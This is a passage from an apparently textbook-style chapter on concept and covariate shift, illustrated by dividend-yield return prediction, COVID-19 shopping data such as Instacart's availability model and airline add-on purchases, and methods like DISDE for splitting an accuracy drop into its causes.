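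Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh ran this regression on annual US returns from 1927 to 2004 in *Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence* (2006 working paper, published in a journal in 2008).

| Period | Slope κ | Standard error | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927–1991 | 0.235 | 0.065 | 8.7% |
| 1992–2004 | 0.235 | 0.134 | 19.9% |
| 1927–2004 | 0.094 | 0.046 | 3.8% |

The slope is the same in both periods but less than half as large when they are pooled. The later period has only 13 years and a large standard error, so the match to three decimals is partly luck. After a small-sample correction, the pooled slope is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. When Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh repeated the regression on successive 30-year windows, the slope ranged from about 0 to 0.5. It was highest in windows ending in the late 1950s and between the early 1980s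 and the mid-1990s, and close to zero in those ending around 2000.

They attribute this to a shift in μ, the normal level of the ratio. The typical yield was about 4.4% up to 1991 and 1.9% afterwards, a fall of 0.835 in the log ratio. A single regression over both periods has only one μ, so nearly every year after 1991 counts as a year of very low yield. Average returns in those years were not as low as such yields would predict, so the fitted regression line is flatter.

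The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. If κ and the average return are the same in both periods and only μ differs, then

pooled slope = κ × (variance of dp around each period's own average) / (variance of dp around the common average)

Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh report standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.42, the square roots of these two variances. The pooled slope should therefore be about 0.235 × 0.26² / 0.42² = 0.090, close to the 0.094 in the table.

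If the ratio halves and stays there, a forecaster who keeps using the old model will predict log returns 0.235 × 0.69 = 0.16 below average. Since the average return is about 9% a year, this means predicting a 7% loss every year for as long as the new level lasts. The ratio actually fell by somewhat more than half, so at the typical yield after 1991 the model predicts log returns about 0.20 below average.

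### Whether the relationship changed depends on the input

Before 1992, a yield of 3% was low, and with a slope of 0.235 it implied a return about 9 points below average. After 1991, the same yield was high for its time and implied a return about 11 points above average. With the yield as the input, p(y|x) clearly changed, but this was not pure concept shift because p(x) also changed drastically.

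The input can also be measured as the difference between the log ratio and its average for the period. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh find that the slope for all 78 years is then 0.235, with no sign of a change in the regression in 1991 (p = 0.88, compared with 0.04 for the raw ratio). The new input also has roughly the same distribution in both periods, at least in its average, so neither p(x) nor p(y|x) changed much.

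The same history therefore contains a large concept shift or almost none, depending on whether the modeller uses the ratio itself or the ratio minus μ. In the previous section's terms, μ is a hidden variable, and subtracting it from the ratio brings it into the model. Concept shift depends on the choice of inputs and outcome, so a claim that "the relationship changed" is incomplete without specifying them.

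A small change may remain even with the adjusted input. If μ fell because investors came to require lower returns, the average return also fell, by about 2.6 points a year on Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. Annual returns are too volatile for 13 years of data to show a change of that size.

Adjusting the normal level after the event can make many unstable relationships look stable. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh limit this risk by choosing the break dates from the history of the ratio alone, without looking at whether returns then become easier to predict. They also estimate that the small sample inflates the adjusted slope by only about 0.02. Their tests firmly reject a constant level but only slightly favour two shifts, in 1954 and 1994, over a single one in 1991. The relationship is stable in both cases, but the slope for the whole period is 0.455 with two shifts, nearly double the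 slope with one.

Calonaci and colleagues let the normal level drift smoothly rather than jump. In data from 1952 to 2019, this tended to predict returns better than assuming a few sudden shifts. But one series of annual yields contains little evidence for deciding whether the change was sudden or incremental.

### What a forecaster could have known at the time

The adjusted ratio depends on an average that nobody knew until the period was over. To see how much this matters, Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh forecast returns for each year from 1946 to 2004 with different amounts of hindsight. The benchmark forecast was the average of all past returns, which ignores the ratio. The table gives the typical size of the forecast errors (the root mean squared error), in percentage points of annual return.

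| Forecast | One shift | Two shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of past returns | 16.05 | 16.05 |
| Unadjusted ratio | 16.85 | 16.85 |
| Ratio adjusted with past data only | 16.46 to 16.80 | (number of shifts also estimated) |
| Levels known in advance, dates estimated | 15.90 | 15.12 |
| Levels and dates both known | 15.58 | 14.21 |

A forecaster who had to estimate both the dates of the shifts and the new levels did better than one who ignored the shifts, but worse than the plain average. A forecaster who knew the levels but not the dates beat the average. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh conclude that the main obstacle was estimating how far the ratio's normal level had moved, rather than when it moved. An investor who recognised in 2001 that the level had shifted in 1995 would have had six observations of the new level.

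Six years of data give only an imprecise estimate of the average. The adjusted log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.26 and a correlation of 0.77 from one year to the next, so six consecutive years estimate its average only about as precisely as one and a half independent observations would, with a standard error of about 0.21. Multiplying by the slope of 0.235 gives an error of about 5 points in every forecast, while the variation in returns that the ratio is supposed to predict is only about 6 points (0.235 × 0.26). Even a drift detector that caught the change promptly would not have solved this problem.

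The experiment probably makes the shift look easier to date than it was, because a forecaster who knows in advance that a second, lower level exists, and exactly where it lies, will recognise it sooner than one who has never seen it.

Investors did have some warning from the ratio. Using only data available at the time, Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh find that by 1994 it had fallen into the lowest 2.5% of the values expected from its history. An investor could have concluded either that shares were extremely expensive and poor returns lay ahead, or that the ratio's normal level had moved and shares were priced normally. Even in 2004, after the crash of the early 2000s, prices would have had to fall another 46% to bring the ratio back to its historical average.

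### Why the normal level might have moved

In the simple model the yield equals r − g, so a modest change in either term has a large effect on the ratio. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh calculate that the 1991 shift required either a fall of 2.6 percentage points in investors' expected long-run return or a rise of 2.5 percentage points in long-run dividend growth.

Economists have proposed that the required return fell because the economy had become less volatile, households had found better ways to share risks, tax rules had changed, and more people had started to own shares, which spreads the risk more widely. Those who favour higher growth as the explanation point to lasting improvements in technology. Economists cannot separate these explanations using the ratio alone, because lower r and higher g reduce it in the same way.

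A more mundane possible explanation is that many companies began to buy back their own shares instead of paying dividends, which lowers the dividend yield without making shares any more expensive. Researchers can check this with the price-earnings ratio, which doesn't involve dividends. In data from 1946 to 2004, Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh find a shift in the inverse of this ratio in 1990, and the slope rises from 0.119 to 0.214 once they allow for it. They attribute less than a quarter of the fall in the dividend-price ratio to a change in the share of profits paid out. An earlier study of breakpoints, *Will the valuation ratios revert to their historical means*, also found that both ratios had probably shifted. It estimated the new average dividend yield at between 1% and 2% and the new average price-earnings ratio at 20 to 25 or higher.

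### Was there ever a relationship?

A simpler explanation for the failure in the 1990s is that the yield never predicted returns reliably. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal and Welch (2004) tested the variables economists had proposed as predictors of the equity premium, the extra return on shares over a safe investment. None would have helped an investor, using only the data available at the time, predict the premium better than the average of past premiums did. In a later version with the same title, Goyal and Welch (2007) added that the models had predicted poorly for thirty years, even on the data used to fit them, and seemed unstable.

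Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, extended the test to 29 variables from papers published after Goyal and Welch's 2008 article, along with 17 older ones, using data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables no longer had a significant relationship with the premium even in the data used to fit the models, and half of the rest forecast poorly. A few still did reasonably well.

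Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, give separate results for the two halves of a sample that ends in 2020. The coefficient on the dividend-price ratio falls from 0.54 in the first half to 0.14 in the second, and the coefficient on the earnings-price ratio falls from 0.97 to 0.04. Both ratios also forecast the equity premium slightly worse than its historical average did.

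These results do not rule out the shifting-level explanation, because Welch and colleagues test the unadjusted ratios. A shift in μ would produce a weak slope in a period that includes the 1990s, but we would also expect one if the earlier relationship had arisen by chance.

Calonaci and colleagues cite John Cochrane's argument that the ratio's apparent ability to predict returns is not a fluke. The ratio moves away from its average and comes back, and by the identity above this must involve unusual returns or unusual dividend growth. If the ratio doesn't predict dividend growth, it must predict returns. The argument is strong as long as the average is constant. If the average, μ, can change, a low yield may be followed by neither poor returns nor fast dividend growth, because the low yield may be the new average.

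There is little disagreement about real-time forecasting, where Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh's own forecasts lose to the historical average, as Goyal and Welch would expect. It is still disputed whether a stable relationship existed despite the forecasting failure. The close match between the predicted and actual pooled slope supports the view that one did, but Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh located the shifts in hindsight, and one or two shifts are a small sample.

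### Finding the breaks with thousands of stocks

A change that can't be detected in one short, noisy series may be detectable in many series that change at the same time. *Break Risk* (Smith and Timmermann, 2020) uses monthly returns on 24,743 US stocks between 1926 and 2015. It assumes that the relationship between the market's dividend-price ratio and returns breaks at the same dates for all stocks, while each stock has its own slope and intercept. Shared dates are plausible if the breaks come from something common to the whole market, such as the reward that investors demand for bearing risk.

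Pooling works only to the extent that each stock adds new information, but stocks tend to rise and fall together. Smith and Timmermann therefore removed the market's overall movement from the unexplained part of each return, which cut the average absolute correlation between stocks from 0.82 to 0.16.

A method that pools data across stocks found eight breaks in the relationship between valuation ratios and returns over 90 years. A test applied to one stock at a time found none for 82% of the stocks. When rerun month by month on past data only, the pooled method detected every break within three to eight months.

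Even when a break is detected early, there are few observations of the new relationship, which is the problem that made the real-time forecasts above fail. Smith and Timmermann therefore started by assuming that returns are barely predictable and let the data move each slope only modestly away from zero. Their forecasts beat the historical average over 1936 to 2015, both for the market and for most individual stocks. Forecasts that allowed for breaks one stock at a time, or that pooled stocks without allowing for breaks, performed much less well.

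The method forecast poorly in the 1990s, however. From December 1990 to April 2000, its forecasts of the return above the safe rate averaged 0.2% a month, when the actual figure was 0.6% and the historical average would have predicted 0.7%. The forecasts were low mainly because the dividend-price ratio was about half its long-run average. The method had lowered the slope, which helped a little, but it dated the nearest break to 1998. A delay of three to eight months is measured from the break date that the method itself later assigns. If the ratio's normal level shifted between 1991 and 1994, as Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh estimate, the method detected the shift years late.

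Smith and Timmermann ran a stricter version that requires returns, dividend growth and the dividend-price ratio to break together. This left five breaks, in 1934, 1939, 1969, 1998 and 2010. They link these to events such as the end of the Great Depression, the outbreak of the Second World War and the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. The links are reasonable, but most years of the past century are close to a crisis, a war or a major financial law. They also mention that breaks may occur because investors learn about a pattern in returns and trade on it, which tends to make the pattern disappear. This resembles the way loan applicants adapted in the previous section.

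### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Comparing stocks with each other at the same date avoids the need to estimate the market's normal level. If every price-earnings ratio doubles, the differences between their logarithms stay the same. Delao, Han and Myers (2025), in *The return of return dominance*, studied these differences among US stocks from 1963 to 2020. More than 75% of the variation in price-earnings ratios between portfolios corresponded to differences in returns over the following years, and less than 25% to differences in earnings growth. The split varied over time, but returns always accounted for the larger part.

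This supports the old idea that high prices relative to earnings tend to be followed by low returns. It doesn't support the forecast for the whole market, because knowing that one stock is expensive compared with another doesn't show whether both are expensive. The comparison also cancels out only shifts that affect all stocks alike. If investors permanently came to value technology companies more highly, for example, the normal differences between stocks would change too.

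Forecasters now often use flexible machine-learning models with many inputs. These may not cope better with changing markets than simpler models, because they need more data and so have to use older data. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) predicted the returns of 17 US industries from 129 inputs, comparing linear models with random forests, and recent data with all available history. In the three recessions between 1990 and 2016, a linear model fitted to the latest 64 months beat a random forest fitted to all available data in more than half of the industries.

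Capponi and colleagues then used a procedure that chose the type of model and the training window each month. It compared the candidates on a stretch of past data, whose length it also chose. They measured success by R², here the share by which a forecast reduces squared error compared with always predicting zero. Over the whole period the procedure reached 0.049, compared with 0.043 for the best rule that judged candidates on a fixed stretch of history. In the 1990 recession it reached 0.027, while a rule that used all available history did worse than predicting zero, at −0.031. In the 2008 crisis the procedure reached 0.041 and the rule that used all available history reached 0.039.

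The gain in 1990 is the most striking result but also the least certain, because that recession covers only five months in their data. These successes do not contradict Goyal and Welch's findings, because they are measured against a benchmark of zero, while Goyal and Welch use the historical average. Capponi and colleagues also prove a limit on the forecast error, with separate terms for concept shift and covariate shift. Their results show that old data can mislead a return model in a recession, but they do not measure how much of the error in the market data comes from a changed relationship and how much comes from inputs that the model had rarely seen.

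## Buying behaviour in 2020

Large retailers get millions of new outcomes a day, while a forecaster of annual share returns gets one a year. When COVID-19 changed what people bought in March 2020, some companies saw their models fail within weeks. It was harder to work out why, because habits, customers, prices and stock all changed at about the same time.

### British households before the lockdown

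The best evidence that the relationship changed comes from shoppers' own records. *Preparing for a pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2021) uses data from 17,093 British households that scan the barcode of everything they bring home. The same households took part from January 2019 to August 2020, so a change in who was shopping cannot explain the results. Spending on staples such as tinned food, pasta and rice began to rise at the end of February. It peaked on 14 March, nine days before the national lockdown, at over 80% above the same day in 2019.

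O'Connell and colleagues compared the four weeks before lockdown with the same weeks of 2019. Out of 138 product categories, 30 rose by more than 25% in quantity, and purchases of soap more than doubled. The quantity a household buys per day is a product of three factors:

shopping trips per day × probability that a trip includes the product × amount bought when it does

On average across the 30 categories, 70% of the increase came from households buying the product on more days. About 90% of that part came from a higher probability of buying the product on a given trip. If x is a household on a shopping trip and y is whether it buys soap, p(y|x) rose sharply while the number of trips rose only a little.

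Prices don't explain the rise either. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Grocery prices and promotions during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), the share of transactions with a price promotion fell from 20.5% to 16.5% only in the first two weeks of lockdown, after the spike. For a couple of weeks in March, British grocery shopping came fairly close to pure concept shift. The inputs changed soon afterwards, when promotions became scarcer and households made 10–15% fewer trips.

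The hidden variable was presumably the fear of shortages or of being stuck at home. *Population-Scale Study of Human Needs During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) reports a possible proxy for it: searches about buying toilet paper, which peaked on 16 March at about 127 times their earlier level. But a sales model trained on ordinary years would have had little chance to learn how many extra packs to predict from such a surge.

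One correction factor for all customers would not have been enough either. Across the 30 categories, households in the highest socio-economic group bought 54% more than in 2019, and those in the lowest group bought 33% more.

### Instacart and the missing groceries

Instacart is an American delivery company whose workers collect customers' orders from supermarkets. It doesn't control the stock, so it uses a model to predict the probability that a worker will find a given item in a given store. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reported that the model's accuracy metric fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March. By 9 June it was back to about 85%.

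Vanian describes the metric as one "used to evaluate how many items are found at a store", so it may measure how often the model was right when it predicted that shoppers would find an item, rather than how often it was right overall. If so, it misses cases where the model hides an item that is on the shelf.

The relationship between a recent sighting of an item and its later availability had almost certainly changed. In February, a shopper who found toilet paper at noon could expect the next one to find it at two o'clock. In mid-March the shelf could be empty within the hour, so the same sighting implied a much lower probability that the next shopper would find any. The meaning of a "not found" result may also have shifted slightly. *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* mentions that the company took on hundreds of thousands of new shoppers, and a newcomer is more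 likely to miss a product that is there.

The inputs were also out of date. In a companion article about the model's later redesign, Instacart writes that shoppers' reports took several hours to reach the old model. Even a model that had learned the right relationship between inputs and outcomes would have failed in the afternoon if its data described the morning's shelves.

In spring 2020, the company addressed both problems. It cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days so that the model would learn the new relationship. Ten days after a sudden change, a ten-day window contains only new data, while nearly two thirds of a four-week window is still old. The company also began scoring items every hour instead of every three hours, which gives the model fresher inputs but doesn't change what it has learned. Engineers tuned the model's settings as well.

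Vanian's figures don't show how much each step contributed to the 24-point recovery. Some of the recovery might have happened without any repair, as panic buying subsided and shops restocked. Conditions also kept changing. In the week before the article appeared, protests over the killing of George Floyd affected which stores were open and how well stocked they were.

Ten days of data is too little for most products. Instacart's catalogue is hundreds of times larger than the number of reports it receives in a day, so many items have few recent reports or none. The later redesign therefore uses several time spans at once:

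- A general score gives the usual probability of finding the item. The system searches for the most local and recent sample that is large enough. For organic bananas, a week of reports from one store may do, while a rarely bought product may need 180 days of reports from the whole country.
- A trending model estimates how far the past half day to 30 days has departed from that usual level.
- A real-time part uses the latest report and the time since it arrived. If a shopper has just found the shelf empty, the system estimates from past restocking times when the item will be back.

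Instacart updates scores in real time only for items with a report in the past ten hours, about 1% of those it scores. It says that scoring the rest less often cut computing costs by about 80%. It also reports better results in an online experiment, but gives no accuracy figure to compare with the 93%, 61% and 85%.

The company also found a way to react before a model has relearned. Instacart shows customers an item only if its predicted probability exceeds a threshold. When predictions become too optimistic, staff can raise the threshold for a certain region, retailer or type of product. This improves decisions without correcting the probabilities themselves. Fewer orders fail, but customers no longer see some items that are in stock.

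### Airline extras

*Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (Garg, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) examines a model that predicts whether an airline's customers will buy optional extras. The airline uses these predictions to set prices. The model was trained on bookings made between March and December 2019. Its AUC (the AUROC described earlier) fell from about 0.75 in training to about 0.50 in use, so it distinguished buyers from non-buyers no better than guessing. Its developers had tested it thoroughly on data held back from training, but those data came from the same months of 2019.

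A fall to 0.50 doesn't prove that the relationship changed. Take the shop from the first section, where half the customers buy with probability 0.8 (type A) and half with probability 0.3 (type B). A model that scores customers by these probabilities also happens to have an AUC of 0.75. If type A's probability drops to 0.3, the AUC drops to 0.50, and this is pure concept shift. If type B customers stop coming instead, the relationship stays the same, but the AUC still drops to 0.50 because all the remaining customers get the same score.

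To look for a change in the relationship itself, Garg and colleagues used causal forests, a method for estimating how the effect of a treatment varies from person to person. They treated the pandemic as the treatment. For a customer with features x, the method estimates

τ(x) = p<sub>1</sub>(y|x) − p<sub>0</sub>(y|x)

where p<sub>0</sub>(y|x) is the probability that such a customer bought the extra before March 2020, and p<sub>1</sub>(y|x) is the probability afterwards. The forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts customers into groups with similar features, and chooses the groups so that the difference between the two periods varies as much as possible among them. Averaging over the trees gives an estimate of τ(x) for each customer, and a customer counts as shifted if the estimate differs significantly from zero.

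Estimating p<sub>1</sub>(y|x) requires purchase records from the pandemic, and the forest needs enough of them for each kind of customer. Garg and colleagues therefore added the bookings from March to August 2020 to the training data and looked for shifted customers in September. The method could describe the change only with about six months of data from after the shock.

The researchers found customers whose purchase probability had changed. Using a second method, which detects only unusual inputs, they also found that all five features in the study had shifted. Customers booked closer to departure, took shorter flights, and more often travelled alone and bought one-way tickets. The fifth feature, length of stay, moved towards zero, partly because the dataset records a one-way ticket as a stay of zero days. Both p(x) and p(y|x) had changed, and working out how much each contributed to the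 fall in AUC would require the formal methods in the next section.

One of the paper's own simulations casts some doubt on how well causal forests separate concept shift from changes in the inputs. Garg and colleagues changed only the rate at which customers arrived, which is a change in the inputs, but the forest classed 23% of the test customers as more likely to buy than before. These may have been false alarms, or the change may have affected purchases through something that the forest's two features (time of booking and number of seats sold) didn't capture.

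Even a correct τ(x) doesn't show that any individual behaved differently. Someone who booked a solo one-way flight three days ahead in 2019 may have been on a business trip, while someone who made the same booking in September 2020 may have been moving back in with family. The airline's model would be wrong whether or not any individual's behaviour had changed.

### Fraud alerts and bulk orders

Several well-known examples from 2020 come from one MIT Technology Review article, *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (Heaven, 2020). Later accounts made some of them more dramatic. The newsletter The Batch wrote that Featurespace, a company that detects card fraud, had "revamped" its models. In the original article, the company's founder, David Excell, says that people were mostly doing less of what they had done before, and that engineers had to step in only for a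 surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools.

That surge would change both the inputs and their relationship to fraud. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 unusual power-tool purchases are fraudulent. If honest purchases triple and fraud stays the same, 20 of 2,960 purchases are fraudulent, and the probability of fraud falls from 2% to about 0.7%. A system that still assumes 2% sends out far too many alerts. The rest of Featurespace's experience suggests that the pandemic did not break every model of consumer behaviour. Its system looks for big-ticket items and spending in new places, and there was less of both.

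Rajeev Sharma of the consultancy Pactera Edge described an Indian supplier of sauces and condiments whose inventory system failed when unusually large orders came in. This was more likely a problem with the inputs than concept shift, because the system had never trained on such a spike and had to extrapolate. A large order may also have come to signal lower demand in the following weeks, since a shop that has stocked up needs less, but Sharma gave no figures to settle this. Consultancies that repair such systems have a reason to emphasise the failures.

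Rael Cline of Nozzle, a firm that advises Amazon sellers on advertising, gave Heaven a better example of a changed relationship. The promised delivery time had become one of the best predictors of whether someone who clicked on an ad would buy, so a bidding model that ignored it would now overvalue clicks on ads from sellers with slow delivery.

*A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) describes two cases that again show the contrast between a change in the inputs and a change in what they mean. Facebook's translation systems began receiving pandemic vocabulary that was new to them. This was a change in p(x), since the older words presumably kept their meanings. At the clothing company Stitch Fix, sales of items such as leggings and yoga pants rose by 350% in a quarter as customers began to work from home. The same customers, with the same purchase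 histories, now wanted different clothes, and the company relied on its human stylists to compensate for the recommendation algorithm.

### Price sensitivity and empty shelves

Pricing models depend on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in quantity sold when the price rises by 1%. A 10% price rise cuts sales by about 20% if the elasticity is −2, and by about 5% if it is −0.5. The elasticity is part of p(y|x), with price as the input and quantity as the outcome. In *Retail Analytics in the New Normal*, Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues (2023) write that demand for many products had "instantly become inelastic" at the start of the pandemic, and cite the prices people paid for hand sanitiser.

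Studies of sales data support a weaker version of this. Chen and Lim (2022), in *Were Consumers Less Price Sensitive to Life Necessities During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, compared nine categories at a Dutch retailer in the year before the pandemic and the year after the first panic buying. Price elasticity was closer to zero in eight of them, but the difference was statistically significant in only four. *Price sensitivity and online shopping behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that online shoppers had also become less sensitive to the price of jeans, which aren't a necessity. In Canada, however, NielsenIQ's *Pricing and promotion sensitivity in Canada after a year with COVID-19* found that the overall response to regular prices was about the same as before, although it had weakened in 41% of categories.

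The largest change among these studies is in demand for home internet connections. *The Transformation of Broadband Demand* (2025) estimates that the price elasticity of demand in the EU went from −0.12 before 2020 to about +0.19 in 2020–2024, which it treats as close to zero. The positive elasticity more likely arose because the need to work and study at home raised demand whatever the price than because higher prices led people to buy more broadband. The estimate may therefore partly reflect that need and not only a weaker response to price.

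Empty shelves can also make shoppers look less sensitive to price than they are. If a shop sells out at £1 and again at £1.50 with the same stock, its sales are equal at both prices and the estimated elasticity is zero, even if fewer people wanted the product at £1.50. Chen and Lim reduced this risk by excluding data from the initial panic.

When a shop runs out of stock, its sales records show only the demand it could meet, and statisticians call such demand censored. In *What Can Stockouts Tell Us About Inflation?*, Cavallo and Kryvtsov (2022) found that shortages multiplied in nearly all sectors early in the pandemic. Suppose a shop stocks 100 packs of flour a day and normally sells 60. If demand jumps to 250, the shop sells 100, so its records show a rise of two thirds when demand has more than quadrupled. A model retrained on these sales would learn to order 100 packs, and the shop would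 keep running out, because the new labels understate how much the relationship between the inputs and demand has changed.

One remedy is to estimate demand from how fast the product sold while it was in stock. If 100 packs of flour sold out in the first four of the shop's ten opening hours, they sold at 25 an hour, which implies demand for 250 packs that day. This estimate will be too high if worried customers came early. Sales of other brands also need correcting, because some people bought them when they couldn't get their usual flour. Adulyasak and colleagues suggest combining recent sales rates with choice models, which estimate how customers divide their purchases among the products on offer.

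The British household figures also record only what people managed to buy, so they probably understate how much soap and pasta people wanted.

Adulyasak and colleagues describe two further problems with retraining on pandemic data. Shoppers made fewer visits and bought more each time, so a model might wrongly attribute the larger baskets to whatever promotion was running. Also, online grocery customers before 2020 were mostly city dwellers comfortable with technology, but a much broader group began to order during the pandemic. This change in customers is largely covariate shift if the model's inputs include each customer's background. Otherwise, the background is a hidden variable, and p(y|x) changes.

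### Which habits lasted

Some of the changes ended before a company could have rebuilt a model to account for them. *Evaluating Amazon Effects and the Limited Impact of COVID-19* (Berke, Calacci and colleagues, 2025) examines longer-term behaviour using the purchase histories of about 5,000 American Amazon customers from 2018 to 2022.

| Behaviour | Change in 2020 | What followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
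| Spending on soap, toiletries and cleaning products, Britain | Nearly 75% above 2019 on 14 March | Close to the 2019 level from the start of lockdown | O'Connell and colleagues |
| Spending on staples, Britain | Over 80% above 2019 on 14 March | Above 2019 until August, but far below the peak | O'Connell and colleagues |
| Purchases on price promotion, UK | Fell by 4 percentage points | Back to normal by early August | Institute for Fiscal Studies |
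| Purchases on quantity promotion, UK | Fell during lockdown | Still lower in early August | Institute for Fiscal Studies |
| Days with an Amazon purchase, US | About 0.56 a month above trend in the first year | No higher than the earlier trend by 2022 | Berke and colleagues |

The Amazon customers went back to the earlier trend rather than to their earlier behaviour. Spending, the number of different products and the number of days with a purchase each grew by more than 85% on average between 2018 and 2022. A model that had learned how often people ordered in 2019 would therefore be wrong in 2022, even if the pandemic had had no lasting effect.

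Whether the pandemic had a lasting effect on buying depends on how buying would have grown without it. Berke and colleagues fitted a straight line to data from the 26 months before March 2020 and extended it for another 32 months. But growth usually slows once most people have adopted a habit. If it would have slowed here, customers who were still on the line in 2022 were buying more than they would have without the pandemic.

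People at the time expected a more lasting change, at least for groceries. In the survey behind *The Enduring Effects of COVID-19 on Travel Behavior in the United States* (2021), only about 10% of respondents had bought groceries online at least once a month before the pandemic. The number of infrequent online grocery shoppers then grew by 78% and hardly changed between the two survey waves, which the study presents as a sign that the habit would last. The Amazon data cover one retailer and all kinds of goods, so they don't refute this. They do suggest that some online grocery shopping was a substitute for going out. In California, Texas and New York, more customers bought groceries on Amazon in months when people spent less time in food shops and pharmacies, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.54.

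## How much model failure comes from concept shift

The airline study in the previous section found that both the customers and their behaviour had changed, but not how much each change had worsened the model's predictions. The airline needs to know this to repair the model. If the errors come from new kinds of customer, it needs more examples of them, but if familiar kinds of customer now behave differently, its old examples are misleading.

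### Dividing a drop in accuracy

A developer would ideally compare the model's error on identical inputs before and after the change. Few cases in a real dataset match exactly, so the comparison has to be an average over some mix of inputs. Neither the source mix nor the target mix will always work, because each may contain inputs that never occur in the other.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare errors on a mix of inputs that the source and target have in common. They call the method DISDE, short for "distribution shift decomposition". If p(x) is the distribution of inputs in the source and q(x) is their distribution in the target, the shared distribution is

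s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where ∝ means that the values are scaled to add up to 1. An input gets a high weight if it is common in both datasets and no weight if it is missing from either.

Let R<sub>p</sub>(x) be the old model's expected error on input x under the source relationship, and R<sub>q</sub>(x) its expected error under the target relationship. E<sub>p</sub>, E<sub>q</sub> and E<sub>s</sub> are averages over the three distributions of inputs. The rise in error, E<sub>q</sub>[R<sub>q</sub>] − E<sub>p</sub>[R<sub>p</sub>], is then the sum of three terms:

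- E<sub>s</sub>[R<sub>p</sub>] − E<sub>p</sub>[R<sub>p</sub>], the effect of a harder mix of familiar inputs;
- E<sub>s</sub>[R<sub>q</sub>] − E<sub>s</sub>[R<sub>p</sub>], the effect of the changed relationship;
- E<sub>q</sub>[R<sub>q</sub>] − E<sub>s</sub>[R<sub>q</sub>], the effect of inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Only the changed-relationship term compares two relationships between inputs and outcomes on the same inputs. Cai and colleagues attribute the other two terms to changed inputs, and say the division between them is partly arbitrary.

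In a version of the shop from the first section, a new type of customer, C, appears after training. The old model predicts "buys" for types A and C and "does not buy" for type B.

| Type | Share of source | Share of target | Share of shared distribution | Error under source relationship | Error under target relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
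| C | 0 | 30% | 0 | unknown | 50% |

The model's error is 24% on the source and 39% on the target. On the shared distribution, it is 25% under the source relationship between inputs and outcomes and 35% under the target relationship. Of the 15-point rise, 1 point comes from a harder mix of inputs, 10 from the changed relationship, and 4 from unfamiliar inputs.

With many inputs, nobody can tabulate p(x) and q(x) like this. DISDE instead trains a second classifier to guess whether an input came from the source or the target. Each source case gets a weight equal to the probability that it came from the target, and each target case gets the reverse. In a pool of 100 source and 100 target customers, 90 are type A and 30 of those come from the target, so a source customer of type A gets a weight of 1/3. The 60 such customers count as 20. The 40 source customers of type B get a weight of 1/2 and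 also count as 20, which gives the equal mix in the table. (If the two samples differ in size, the weights need a correction.)

The method needs labelled outcomes from the target, but fewer than training a new model would, because it estimates a few averages instead of the whole relationship between inputs and outcomes.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on census data in which they knew what had changed. They trained a model in West Virginia to predict who has a job and deliberately left out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. DISDE attributed a substantial part of the drop to a changed relationship between the inputs and employment, as it should when the model lacks a variable that differs between the two states. A model that included education reached 70% in Maryland.

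In another test, the training data covered only people aged 25 or under, and the target was the general population. DISDE attributed the accuracy drop mainly to unfamiliar inputs, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but overrepresented the young, the harder-mix term was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

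### What the changed-relationship term measures

The changed-relationship term can include error that retraining would not remove. In the example, type A's probability of buying has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, so "buys" is still the best guess. DISDE attributes 10 points to the changed relationship, but retraining on the same inputs would recover none of them.

The term is also a net figure. In the first section's shop example where both types become less likely to buy, the term is zero because the old model's gain on type B cancels its loss on type A.

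Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, measure how far the data have moved, whatever this does to a model's accuracy. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. It splits exactly into a part for the inputs and a part for the relationship:

KL<sub>X,Y</sub> = KL<sub>X</sub> + KL<sub>Y|X</sub>

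For the shop in which both types buy less, KL<sub>X</sub> is zero and KL<sub>Y|X</sub> is about 0.11, so this measure registers a change that did not reduce the model's accuracy. It would be better for a shop that relies on the predicted probabilities, while DISDE (with yes-or-no errors) would be better for one that wants to know why its guesses got worse.

DISDE's result also depends on the choice of shared distribution. Cai and colleagues mention an alternative proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x). In the example with type C, using it would reduce the changed-relationship term from 10 points to 8.6, or from 67% of the rise to 57%. They found that the choice made little difference to their conclusions on real data, but it could matter when the share is close to a cut-off such as "more than half".

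In *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), Zhang, Singh and colleagues divide the change in performance among the parts of a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. A part's share can be negative, since some changes reduce the error. However, the method requires knowing the graph. When the researchers used a wrong one in a simulation of concept shift, the method attributed the change in performance partly to p(y) and partly to p(x|y).

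### When source and target barely overlap

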